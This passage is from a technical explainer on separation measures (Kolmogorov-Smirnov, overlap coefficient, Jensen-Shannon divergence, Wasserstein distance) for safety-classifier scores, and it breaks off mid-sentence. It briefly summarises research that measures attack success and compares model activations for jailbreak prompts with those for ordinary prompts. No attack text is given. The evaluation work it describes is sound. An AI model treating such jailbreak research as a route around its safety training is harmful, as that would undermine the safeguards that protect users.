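The best threshold may also be only slightly better than nearby ones. In the worked example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers TPR − FPR from 0.60 to 0.55, which many operators would accept in order to cut FPR from 0.25 to 0.10.

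### The size of KS and the p-value of the KS test

Statistical software usually reports the KS statistic with a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if both samples came from the same distribution. The p-value depends on the size of the test set as well as on the separation, so it does not measure how good a classifier is.

For n safe and m unsafe examples, the test uses KS multiplied by √(nm/(n + m)). As *A Shortcut to Statistically Steady-State Turbulence with Flow Matching* (2026) explains, this product has a known limiting distribution when the samples come from the same source, whatever that source looks like. For large samples, a good approximation is

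p ≈ 2 exp(−2 × KS² × nm/(n + m)).

This gives the following values:

| Examples per class | KS | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10,000 | 0.60 | 10⁻¹⁵⁶³ |

With 10,000 examples per class, even a nearly useless classifier, whose TPR never exceeds its FPR by more than 5 percentage points, has an extremely small p-value. A KS of 0.50 is not statistically significant with 10 examples per class. The last p-value in the table is too small for standard computer arithmetic to represent. Because its pooled samples contain about 10,000 values, the turbulence paper reports KS without the p-value. The formula also assumes continuous scores, so the p-value it gives is too high when many scores are tied, as in the worked example.

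The test is more useful for drift monitoring, where the goal is to detect any change. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) computes KS between a sliding window of a classifier's latest scores and a fixed reference sample. Because the reference never updates, slow drift cannot become part of it. The system also compares the classifier's internal vectors for the inputs, because these can shift while the score distribution stays the same.

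### The overlap coefficient

OVL adds up, over all scores, the smaller of the two classes' shares. For continuous scores the sum becomes an integral over the smaller of the two densities:

OVL = ∫ min(f_S(x), f_U(x)) dx.

In a plot of both densities, this is the area that lies under both curves. For the worked example the calculation is:

| Score | Safe share | Unsafe share | Smaller share | Absolute difference |
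|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

OVL is 0.40, so the two distributions share 40% of their mass. Unlike the other four measures, it is lower for a better classifier.

Murray Weitzman introduced the overlap coefficient (OVL) in 1970 to compare the incomes of white and Black families in the United States. *Measuring Distribution Similarities Between Samples* also credits earlier work by Gini and Livada. People without statistical training can understand OVL. For this reason, *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) recommends that lenders use it to check whether current applicants resemble those a credit model was built on.

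The total variation distance is 1 − OVL. It also equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' shares, which is 1.20/2 = 0.60 here. The two formulas agree because the smaller of two numbers a and b is ½(a + b − |a − b|), and each class's shares add up to 1.

Some papers leave out the factor of one half, so their total variation distance runs from 0 to 2. Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, state that for the best possible score, AUC − 0.5 lies between a quarter and a half of the total variation distance. These bounds hold only on the larger scale. In the worked example, AUC − 0.5 is 0.3685 and the distance on that scale is 1.20, so the bounds are 0.30 and 0.60. With the factor of one half, the distance would be 0.60 and the bounds would be 0.15 and 0.30, which exclude 0.3685.

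### The lowest error any rule can reach

OVL determines the lowest error rate that any decision rule based on the score can achieve when the classes are equal in size. At each score, flagging the examples misclassifies the safe ones, and not flagging them misclassifies the unsafe ones. The best rule uses whichever option produces fewer errors at that score. In the worked example, this leaves 5 + 10 + 15 + 8 + 2 = 40 errors among 200 prompts, an error rate of 20%.

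In general, the smaller shares add up to OVL, and each class makes up half of the examples, so the lowest possible error rate is OVL/2. Flagging at 0.5 reaches this minimum in the worked example, with 15 misses and 25 false alarms. The limit applies only to rules that use only this score. A different classifier, or a person reading the prompts, might make fewer errors on the same examples.

For unequal classes, the shares need weights. The lowest error rate is then

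∫ min(π f_U(x), (1 − π) f_S(x)) dx.

If one prompt in ten is unsafe, the lowest possible error rate in the worked example is 8.3%, achieved by flagging only prompts that score 0.9. A filter that never flagged anything would have an error rate of 10%, so by this standard the classifier hardly helps. Flagging at 0.5 would give an error rate of 24%. OVL/2 is the lowest possible balanced error (the average of the miss rate and the FPR), so it does not predict the error rate in deployment.

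The best balanced accuracy is accordingly 1 − OVL/2, or 0.80 in the worked example. Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, instead give the name "accuracy" to 1 − OVL. They apply it to two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means that are μ apart, for which OVL = 2Φ(−μ/2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The two quantities differ considerably:

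| Distance between means, μ | OVL | 1 − OVL | Best balanced accuracy, 1 − OVL/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.617 | 0.383 | 0.691 |
| 2 | 0.317 | 0.683 | 0.841 |
| 3 | 0.134 | 0.866 | 0.933 |

For identical distributions, 1 − OVL is 0, but guessing would still be right half the time. The two columns rank classifiers in the same order, so the name is harmless within a single comparison, but it would mislead a reader who compared a value of 0.683 with another classifier's accuracy.

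The paper is mainly about training language models to be safe. Haldar and colleagues argue that several common training methods implicitly measure how far apart wanted and unwanted responses are. One of these methods, KTO, trains on responses labeled wanted or unwanted, and its loss has the same form as the errors above. Each response gets a value between 0 and 1 during training, and the loss is the average shortfall from 1 on wanted responses plus the average value on unwanted ones. The loss is lowest when every response that is more common among the wanted ones gets 1 and every other response gets 0. This minimum equals the overlap of the two distributions, which the paper writes as 1 minus the total variation distance. The result assumes that the model can learn any such assignment, which a real model can only approximate.

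Haldar and colleagues also tested whether models that separate safe from harmful prompts more clearly in their internal representations are harder to attack. They trained each of five language models with four methods and measured separation with the Bhattacharyya distance, which also grows as two distributions overlap less. Across these models, the distance had a correlation of −0.44 with the attack success rate, so greater separation was loosely associated with fewer successful attacks. Among the four versions of Llama 2 7B, however, no attacks succeeded against the one with the smallest distance, while 8% succeeded against the one with the largest.

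### When KS equals 1 − OVL

In the worked example, KS and 1 − OVL are both 0.60. The two quantities are equal whenever the two densities cross exactly once. We can prove this by tracking the gap F_S(x) − F_U(x) as x moves from the lowest score to the highest.

1. The gap starts at 0 and ends at 0. It rises where f_S is larger than f_U and falls where f_U is larger.
2. Both densities have a total area of 1, so the total rise equals the total fall. The sum of the absolute differences is the rise plus the fall, and half of that is the total rise. The total rise is therefore the total variation distance, 1 − OVL.
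3. If the densities cross once, with safe examples more common below the crossing and unsafe ones above it, the gap rises all the way to the crossing and then falls all the way back. Its highest point, which is KS, equals the total rise.
4. If the densities cross more than once, the gap rises or falls in several separate stretches. It never gets as far from 0 as the total rise, so KS is smaller than 1 − OVL.

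For scores with discrete levels, the two distributions cross where the class with the larger share changes from one level to the next. In the worked example, this happens between 0.3 and 0.5, so the best threshold is 0.5. For continuous scores, the best threshold is the score at which the two densities are equal.

For an example with more crossings, suppose another classifier gives a score of 0.7 to the prompts that scored 0.3, and 0.3 to those that scored 0.7. This might happen if it scored harmless prompts with alarming words too high and politely worded harmful prompts too low.

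| Score | Safe share | Unsafe share | Gap between cumulative distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.00 |

OVL is still 0.40, because the smaller shares are the same numbers in a different order, but KS has dropped from 0.60 to 0.45. The best single threshold is now 0.3, with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.50. A rule with several cut points can do better by flagging prompts that score 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 and letting those at 0.7 pass. Its TPR is 0.85 and its FPR is 0.25, so the difference is 0.60 again.

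This rule follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which Chen and Lei use to define the best possible separation of two distributions. Under the lemma, the best trade-off between TPR and FPR comes from a threshold on the likelihood ratio f_U/f_S rather than on the score itself. Flagging every score at which this ratio is above 1 gives the lowest balanced error. If the ratio rises with the score, a threshold on the score works equally well. If the ratio goes up and down, OVL still reflects the performance of the best rule, but KS reflects only that of the best single threshold. The difference is largest when unsafe scores lie on both sides of the safe ones.

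For an ordinary safety classifier with one threshold, KS is therefore a more realistic measure than 1 − OVL. Few operators would block a prompt that scored 0.3 and allow one that scored 0.7, especially since the pattern behind such a rule might be due to chance in the test set. But a large difference between KS and 1 − OVL on a large test set suggests that the scores contain information that a single threshold doesn't use.

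Sewak and Hothorn (2022), in *Transformation models for ROC analysis*, equate Youden's index with 1 − OVL without mentioning the single-crossing condition. The omission doesn't affect their own results, because the model they then use assumes that the two distributions differ only by a shift after some order-preserving change, which under their assumptions gives one crossing. Alcaraz-Peñalba, Franco-Pereira and Pardo (2026), in *Generalized confidence intervals for the covariate-specific overlap coefficient*, state the condition and credit it to work by Samawi and colleagues in 2017. There is a similar confusion about the maximum value of KS in the turbulence paper, which describes a KS of 1 as meaning that the two samples have no values in common. Samples whose values alternate along the scale also have no values in common, but their KS can be well below 1.

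There are several ways to tell whether the densities cross only once:

- For two normal distributions with different means, Alcaraz-Peñalba and colleagues point out that the condition holds only if the variances are equal. However, the second crossing often makes little difference. If a probe's scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for safe prompts, and mean 2 and standard deviation 2 for unsafe ones, the densities cross at −2.57 and 1.24. KS is 0.541 and 1 − OVL is 0.547.
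- If the likelihood ratio rises with the score, it can pass 1 only once. Hu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical inference for the two-sample problem under likelihood ratio ordering*, show that the ROC curve is then concave, which means that it never gets steeper from left to right. In the worked example the ratios are 0.1, 0.4, 1.33, 3.75 and 17.5.
- If the scores are calibrated, the densities cross once, at a score equal to the share of unsafe examples. Stern (2021), in *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models*, derives this for medical risk scores. Among examples with a calibrated score of r, a share r is unsafe, so the likelihood ratio is r/(1 − r) times a constant, which rises with r.

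A calibrated classifier can still have a large OVL. If its scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, Stern's formula gives an OVL of 0.5, and even the best rule misclassifies a quarter of the examples.

OVL does not extend well to three classes, such as the safe, dual-use and unsafe labels that some judges use. Zhang, Inácio and de Carvalho (2025), in *The underlap coefficient as a measure of a biomarker's discriminatory ability*, give an example in which the mass shared by all three groups is only 0.04, although two of the groups are almost indistinguishable. They propose the underlap coefficient, which integrates the largest of the densities at each point instead of the smallest. It runs from 1, for three identical groups, to 3, for three completely separate ones, and can be read as the effective number of groups. In their example it is 2.03 and rises to 2.38 when the two similar groups move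 apart, while the three-class OVL stays at 0.04. For two classes, the underlap coefficient equals 2 − OVL and so gives the same information.

### Estimating OVL from continuous scores

When scores have only a few levels, OVL is a simple sum. With continuous scores, every example can have a different score, and the same sum then gives 0 even for a useless classifier. Unlike KS, OVL therefore requires testers to smooth continuous scores first, and the result depends on how they smooth them.

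A histogram estimate of OVL groups the scores into bins and adds up the smaller of the two classes' shares in each bin. Merging two bins can only raise the estimate or leave it unchanged. In the worked example, a single boundary between 0.3 and 0.5 still gives 0.40, because the densities cross there. A boundary between 0.5 and 0.7 puts examples from both sides of the crossing into one bin, and the estimate rises to 0.45. Very narrow bins make the estimate too low, because most of them contain examples from only one class by chance. With fixed bins, the estimate can also change when the scores are rescaled, although the true OVL, like KS, stays the same under any order-preserving change.

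Kernel density estimation replaces each score with a small smooth bump, usually a normal curve, and averages the bumps. For n scores x₁, ..., xₙ, the estimated density is

f(x) = (1/nh) Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h),

where K is the shape of the bump and h, the bandwidth, is its width. *Arrow plot*, which uses OVL to find genes that behave differently in two groups of samples, gives a standard rule for the bandwidth, h = 1.06 × s × n^(−1/5), where s is the standard deviation of the scores. It warns that this rule can smooth too much if the distribution has several peaks.

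Guard models often produce such distributions, with most scores close to 0 or 1. Suppose 80 of 100 safe prompts score 0.01 and the other 20 score 0.99, while 20 of 100 unsafe prompts score 0.01 and the other 80 score 0.99. The true OVL is 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. The standard deviation in each class is 0.39, so the rule gives a bandwidth of about 0.165. A bump of this width centred on 0.01 has 48% of its mass below 0, where no score can be, and one centred on 0.99 has 48% above 1. If the software integrates only from 0 to 1, it loses this mass and returns an OVL of about 0.21. The total variation distance then appears to be 0.79 instead of 0.60.

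Integrating over the whole number line recovers the lost mass and returns the estimate to about 0.40 in this example. But the bumps are still too wide to show differences near the ends. If the 20 unsafe prompts at 0.01 scored 0.05 instead, they would no longer share a score with any safe prompt, and the true OVL would halve to 0.20, but the kernel estimate would barely change. A common alternative, which Hu and colleagues use in their comparisons, bases the bandwidth on the interquartile range if that gives a smaller value. Here, more than three quarters of the prompts within each class have the same score, so the interquartile range and therefore the bandwidth are 0, and the method fails.

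One remedy is to convert the scores to log-odds before smoothing, which spreads out the values near 0 and 1 and removes the boundaries. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds and need separate treatment. Another remedy is to reflect the part of each bump that extends past 0 or 1 back inside the range. If many examples have exactly the same score, it is better to count that score separately and smooth only the rest.

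Another way to avoid smoothing is to assume a shape for the distributions. For two normal distributions with equal variances, *Not normal* gives OVL as 2Φ(−|d|/2), where d is the difference between the means divided by the standard deviation. In the worked example, d is 1.73 and the formula gives 0.39, close to the true 0.40. For the guard model with scores at 0.01 and 0.99, the formula gives 0.45.

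Alcaraz-Peñalba and colleagues extend the normal model so that the means depend on another variable. They use it to measure how well blood glucose identifies diabetes at different ages. The same approach could test whether a safety classifier separates short prompts better than long ones, if the classifier's scores are roughly normal, perhaps after a transformation. A probe's unbounded scores are more likely to meet this condition than probabilities that cluster at 0 and 1.

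## Jensen-Shannon divergence: how much a score tells about the class

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence measures how much a score reduces uncertainty about whether an example is safe or unsafe. In bits, it runs from 0, when the two classes have identical score distributions, to 1, when they have no scores in common. Unlike the overlap coefficient, which gives only the error rate of the best decision rule, the JS divergence also depends on whether the errors occur evenly across all scores or mostly at a few uncertain ones.

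### Entropy and Kullback-Leibler divergence

Entropy measures how uncertain a random outcome is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H(P) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.469 bits, and an outcome that is certain has 0 bits. In the worked example, the safe class's scores have an entropy of 1.815 bits and the unsafe class's scores have 2.064 bits. The unsafe class has higher entropy because its scores are spread more evenly over the five levels.

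The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions P and Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The KL divergence from P to Q is the number of extra bits per outcome needed to store data from P with a code designed for Q. The order of the distributions matters. In the worked example, the KL divergence is 1.694 bits from the safe class to the unsafe class and 1.802 bits in the other direction.

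More seriously, the KL divergence can be infinite. Only two safe prompts in the worked example score 0.9. If both had scored 0.7 instead, the safe share at 0.9 would be 0, and the sum for D(unsafe‖safe) would include 0.35 × log₂(0.35/0), which is infinite. Changing the scores of two prompts out of 200 would therefore raise the divergence from 1.802 bits to infinity. *GEMCo* (2026) points out that empty categories like this are common in small datasets. Partly for this reason, it uses the JS divergence to compare confidential counselling transcripts with a substitute dataset that researchers can release.

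The sum of the KL divergences in both directions is symmetric, but it can still be infinite. Lenders call this sum the population stability index and use it to monitor drift. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends the JS divergence where distributions barely overlap, but notes that the index's extreme sensitivity can help detect drift in a stable environment.

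### Comparing each class with the average

Jianhua Lin described the JS divergence in a 1991 paper, and Briët, Harremoës and Topsøe (2008), in *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, trace an implicit version to earlier work by Wong and You. Instead of comparing the classes with each other, it compares each with their average. If S and U are the safe and unsafe distributions and M = ½(S + U), then

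JS = ½ D(S‖M) + ½ D(U‖M).

At every score, M has at least half the mass of each class. The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore at most 2, and its base-2 logarithm is at most 1, so the JS divergence is always finite and at most 1 bit.

Writing out the logarithms gives an equivalent formula that is easier to compute:

JS = H(M) − ½(H(S) + H(U)).

In the worked example, the average distribution is 0.275, 0.175, 0.175, 0.19 and 0.185, with an entropy of 2.298 bits. Subtracting the mean entropy of the two classes gives a JS divergence of 0.358 bits. Moving the two safe prompts from 0.9 to 0.7 raises it only to 0.393.

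The JS divergence depends on the share of each class at each score but not on the order of the scores. Swapping the prompts at 0.3 with those at 0.7, which lowered KS but not OVL, leaves the JS divergence at 0.358, and so does reversing all the scores.

Computing Jensen-Shannon divergence from continuous scores requires binning them or estimating their densities first, as with the overlap coefficient. The estimated divergence tends to be too high when there are many bins and few examples, and fixed bins can hide a difference between the classes when all the scores fall in a narrow range.

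### What a score reveals about the class

Suppose we flip a fair coin to choose the safe or the unsafe class, draw a random prompt from that class, and reveal only the prompt's score. The JS divergence is the average number of bits that the score provides about the result of the coin flip. This is called the mutual information between the class and the score. The documentation of dit, a Python package for information theory, explains the same idea with two urns of coloured balls, where a ball's colour gives information about which urn it came from.

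Before we see the score, the uncertainty about the class is 1 bit. At a score of 0.9, there are 35 unsafe prompts and 2 safe ones, so the chance that the prompt is unsafe is 35/37, or 94.6%. The entropy of a 94.6% chance is 0.303 bits, so a score of 0.9 has removed 0.697 bits of uncertainty. The same calculation for every level gives:

| Score | Share of prompts | Chance of unsafe | Uncertainty left (bits) | Bits learned | Share × bits learned |
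|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.275 | 9.1% | 0.439 | 0.561 | 0.1541 |
| 0.3 | 0.175 | 28.6% | 0.863 | 0.137 | 0.0240 |
| 0.5 | 0.175 | 57.1% | 0.985 | 0.015 | 0.0026 |
| 0.7 | 0.190 | 78.9% | 0.742 | 0.258 | 0.0489 |
| 0.9 | 0.185 | 94.6% | 0.303 | 0.697 | 0.1289 |
| Total | 1.000 | | | | 0.3585 |

The total is the JS divergence because class and score provide the same amount of information about each other. Learning the class reduces the uncertainty about the score from H(M) to the average of H(S) and H(U), and this reduction is the difference in the entropy formula.

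Nearly four fifths of the information comes from scores of 0.1 and 0.9. A score of 0.5 provides almost none, because safe and unsafe prompts are almost equally common at that score. Replacing the scores with verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 would reduce the JS divergence to 0.282 bits, since a prompt scored 0.5 would then get the same verdict as one scored 0.9.

The average uncertainty left, 1 − 0.358 = 0.642 bits, is also the lowest possible log loss for classes of equal size. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. To reach 0.642, a classifier's predicted probabilities must match the chances in the table. Using the raw scores 0.1 to 0.9 as probabilities gives 0.654, so poor calibration adds only 0.012 bits here. A badly calibrated classifier can have a much higher log loss with the same JS divergence.

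Haldar and colleagues apply this relation to BCO, a training method that uses the same kind of data as KTO. BCO's loss is the sum of the average log losses on the two kinds of response, measured with natural logarithms, so its minimum is ln 4 − 2 × JS. For the distributions in the worked example, the minimum is 1.386 − 2 × 0.248 ≈ 0.889.

### When unsafe content is rare

A fair coin is a poor model of traffic in which one prompt in a hundred is unsafe. Lin also defined a version of the divergence with unequal weights. If π is the share of unsafe examples,

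JS(π) = H((1 − π)S + πU) − (1 − π)H(S) − πH(U).

This is the average number of bits the score provides about the class of a random prompt from that traffic. Its maximum is now the entropy of the class, h(π) = −π log₂ π − (1 − π) log₂(1 − π), rather than 1. Guessing "safe" for every prompt would already be right 99% of the time, so the score can add little information about the class.

The table below includes the three-level classifier introduced with partial AUC. That classifier gives its highest score to 60 of 100 unsafe prompts and 2 of 100 safe ones. The table's percentages are shares of the maximum.

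| Share of unsafe prompts | Maximum, h(π) | Five-level classifier | Three-level classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.358 (36%) | 0.337 (34%) |
| 10% | 0.469 | 0.145 (31%) | 0.171 (36%) |
| 1% | 0.081 | 0.018 (22%) | 0.023 (29%) |

The five-level classifier is slightly better when safe and unsafe prompts are weighted equally, but the three-level one is better when unsafe prompts are rare. When most traffic is safe, a score is informative if safe prompts almost never receive it. If 1% of prompts are unsafe, a prompt with the top score has a 15% chance of being unsafe with the five-level classifier and a 23% chance with the three-level one.

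Equal weights suit a comparison of the two distributions, while weights that match the class proportions in real traffic show how informative the scores will be in deployment. Testers can use unequal weights without noticing, because software that computes mutual information directly from labelled examples uses the class proportions of the test set. With 900 safe and 100 unsafe prompts, it would give the five-level classifier 0.145 bits rather than the 0.358 bits obtained with equal weights. Dividing by h(π) makes the values easier to compare but, as the percentages in the table show, does not remove the effect of the class proportions.

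### Bounds from the total variation distance

The total variation distance T, which is 1 − OVL, limits how large or small the JS divergence can be. With equal class weights,

1 − h((1 − T)/2) ≤ JS ≤ T.

Both limits follow from the error rate of the best rule:

1. At each score, let e be the share of prompts that the best rule misclassifies. It is never more than one half. Its average over all prompts is OVL/2, which equals (1 − T)/2.
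2. The uncertainty left at that score is h(e), so the JS divergence is 1 minus the average of h(e).
3. The curve of h bends downwards, so the average of h(e) is at most h of the average e. This gives the lower limit, 1 − h((1 − T)/2).
4. Between 0 and one half, the curve is never below the straight line 2e. The average of h(e) is therefore at least 2 × (1 − T)/2 = 1 − T, which gives the upper limit, T.

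In the worked example, T is 0.60, so the JS divergence must be between 1 − h(0.20) = 0.278 and 0.60. Its actual value is 0.358, which is nearer the lower limit.

Sason (2014), in *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures*, gives a pair of distributions that reaches the lower limit exactly, and Briët and colleagues describe pairs that reach each limit. For T = 0.60, they correspond to these classifiers:

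| Classifier | Safe prompts | Unsafe prompts | Lowest error rate | JS (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally uncertain everywhere | 80 low, 20 high | 20 low, 80 high | 20% | 0.278 |
| Worked example | five levels | five levels | 20% | 0.358 |
| Certain or uninformative | 60 low, 40 medium | 40 medium, 60 high | 20% | 0.600 |

All three classifiers have the same OVL, KS and lowest error rate, but the third makes all its errors at the medium score. Its operator could act on the low and high scores automatically and have people review the 40% of prompts that score medium. With the first classifier, every verdict has a 20% chance of being wrong, so there is no obvious group to review.

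A classifier needs at least three score levels to reach the upper limit. One that gives only verdicts can reach at most 0.396 bits when T is 0.60, according to the formula that Briët and colleagues derive for two levels. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) gives a simpler but weaker lower limit of T²/(2 ln 2) bits, or 0.260 here. The formula in the lectures looks different because they define total variation on a scale from 0 to 2.

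Scores with a small JS divergence can still be useful if several are available from the same source. For example, an operator might want to know whether an account sends safe or unsafe prompts, assuming it sends only one kind. Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026), in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, analyse how many independent samples are enough to identify their source at a chosen error rate. If the operator adds the log-likelihood ratios of the scores, a number proportional to 1/JS is enough. If the operator classifies each score separately and takes the majority verdict, the sufficient number grows as 1/JS². Halving the JS divergence would double the sufficient number of prompts in the first case and quadruple it in the second.

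The upper limit above helps explain the square. If the verdicts are equally reliable for both classes, each is right with probability ½ + T/2, and the number of votes needed grows roughly as 1/T². Since T is at least as large as JS, a number proportional to 1/JS² is always enough. These results are less reassuring for real accounts, whose prompts are often related and may be a mix of safe and unsafe.

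### Bits, nats and the square root

Papers and software report the JS divergence in several forms, often under similar names. Natural logarithms give a value in nats instead of bits, and 1 bit is 0.693 nats. Some authors report the square root, usually called the Jensen-Shannon distance. Sason leaves out the factor of one half, which doubles the value. The worked example gives a different number in each form:

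| Form | Worked example | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence in bits | 0.358 | 1 |
| Divergence in nats | 0.248 | 0.693 |
| Square root of the value in bits | 0.599 | 1 |
| Square root of the value in nats | 0.498 | 0.833 |
| Without the half, in nats | 0.497 | 1.386 |

The last two values are almost equal although they measure different things. A value of 0.65 would be close to the maximum in nats but not in bits. *GEMCo* uses base-2 logarithms and states a maximum of 1, whereas *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* uses natural logarithms and states a maximum of log 2. Stating the maximum makes the unit clear.

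The `jensenshannon` function in the Python library SciPy returns the square root of the divergence. It uses natural logarithms by default, so it would return 0.498 for the worked example. To get the divergence in bits, the user has to set the base to 2 and square the result. The function also rescales its inputs to add up to 1, which is convenient for counts per score level. But if it were given two equally long lists of raw scores, it would treat each score as the weight of a category and return a meaningless number instead of an error.

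The square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence has the mathematical advantage of being a metric. This means that it is zero only for identical distributions, is the same in both directions, and satisfies the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third distribution is never shorter than the direct route. Endres and Schindelin (2003) showed this in *A new metric for probability distributions*.

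The JS divergence itself does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose a classifier output has only two levels, and three groups of prompts have shares of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) at those levels. The divergence between the first and last groups is 1 bit, but their divergences from the middle group are 0.311 bits each and add up to 0.623. The square roots of those two divergences are 0.558 each and add up to 1.116, which is more than the square root for the first and last groups, which is 1.

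The square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence is a metric, so testers can use it to compare several groups, such as safe, dual-use and unsafe prompts, with methods that require one. For one safe class and one unsafe class, the divergence and its square root rank classifiers in the same order, but the square root makes small differences look bigger. For example, a divergence of 0.01 bits becomes a distance of 0.1.

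*Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) goes further and assumes that the metric property allows distances to be added and subtracted. The triangle inequality only guarantees that the sum of two steps is at least the direct distance. In the example with three groups, the sum exceeds the greatest possible distance.

### Separation inside language models

Researchers have also used the JS divergence to compare how a language model internally processes safe and unsafe prompts. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *N-GLARE*, propose a way to assess a model's safety without generating responses. Their method has four main steps:

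1. It runs the model on ordinary prompts and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. Just before each response, it records the activations and averages them within groups of layers.
2. It finds the main directions in which the activations for ordinary prompts vary.
3. As a conversation or a prompt gets longer, the activations move. The method computes the angle between each movement and the direction that leads away from ordinary prompts. An angle below 90 degrees means that the activations are becoming less like those for ordinary prompts.
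4. It divides the sequence into stages, computes the JS divergence between the angles for jailbreaks and ordinary prompts at each stage, and combines the results into one value for the model.

Lin and colleagues tested more than 40 models and 20 attack strategies. They report that the resulting ranking closely matched the safety ranking from conventional attack tests, while using less than 1% of the tokens and running time. Among versions of Qwen3-4B, those with more safety training separated jailbreaks from ordinary prompts more widely. Less intuitively, these versions' activations for jailbreaks were also further from an idealised pattern for refusals.

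*Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) uses the divergence to measure how far apart the activations for safe and unsafe prompts are in each layer of Llama 3 8B Instruct, before and after fine-tuning with a method called REPBEND. The separation was larger after fine-tuning, especially in the later layers, which the paper cautiously interprets as a sign that the model can distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

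These values describe a model's activations, so they can't be compared with the JS divergence of a safety classifier's scores. A model can also represent a jailbreak differently from an ordinary prompt and still comply with it. Agreement with attack tests is therefore much better evidence for N-GLARE than the size of the divergence alone.

### Why the value stops at 1

If the two classes have no scores in common, the score identifies the class. It then provides the full 1 bit of information in the coin flip. *Lectures on Entropy* proves that the divergence reaches this maximum only when the classes share no scores.

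JS divergence does not depend on how far apart the scores are. Suppose classifier A scores every safe prompt 0.1 and every unsafe prompt 0.9, while classifier B scores them 0.49 and 0.51. Both classifiers have a JS divergence of 1 bit, an AUC and KS of 1, and an OVL of 0.

*Transforming User Defined Criteria* considers this an advantage. It has a language model score texts on several criteria, then uses the square root of the divergence to measure how well each criterion separates two groups of texts. Language models may score similar texts so consistently that a small difference in score separates the groups completely, and under the paper's approach such a criterion should receive the maximum value.

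For a safety classifier, however, the size of the gap can matter. With a threshold of 0.51, classifier B would flag every safe prompt if the safe prompts' scores rose by 0.02. With a threshold of 0.9, classifier A would do so only if they rose by 0.80.

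## Wasserstein distance: how far apart the scores lie

The first Wasserstein distance, W1, is the smallest average distance that scores must move to turn one class's distribution into the other's. Of the five measures, only W1 depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Classifier A from the last example, with scores of 0.1 and 0.9, has a W1 of 0.80, while classifier B, with scores of 0.49 and 0.51, has a W1 of 0.02. But converting the scores to another scale also changes W1, even if the ranking of the prompts stays the same.

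### Moving one distribution onto the other

W1 is also known as the earth mover's distance, because we can picture one distribution as a pile of earth and the other as the shape we want to give it. The cost of a plan is the amount of earth moved times the distance. If S and U are a safe and an unsafe score, then

W1 = min E|S − U|,

where the minimum is over all ways of pairing the safe scores with the unsafe ones.

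For scores on a line, one of the cheapest plans is to keep them in order. The lowest safe score moves to the lowest unsafe score, the second lowest to the second lowest, and so on. In the worked example, this gives the following moves:

| Safe prompts moved | From | To | Distance | Prompts × distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 8.0 |
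| 15 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 9.0 |
| 15 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 38.6 for 100 prompts, so W1 is 0.386.

*On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* (Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi, 2015) proves, by comparing pairs of moves that cross, that keeping the scores in order minimizes the total distance moved. Moving one score from 0.1 to 0.7 and another from 0.5 to 0.3 gives a total of 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. Swapping their destinations reduces the total to 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The proof treats every such swap as a reduction, but for W1 a swap can also leave the total unchanged, so keeping the order still gives the minimum, though other plans may give it too.

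"First" refers to the power to which the distances are raised. The second Wasserstein distance is the square root of the average squared distance, which gives long moves more weight. It is 0.421 in the worked example.

### The area between the cumulative distributions

There is a quicker way to calculate W1, which does not require a plan. In the worked example, 50 safe prompts score 0.1 but only 5 unsafe ones do. Any plan must therefore move at least 45 safe prompts across the gap between 0.1 and 0.3, which is 0.2 wide. By the same reasoning, at least 60 must cross the next gap, 55 the one after it, and 33 the last. No plan can cost less than

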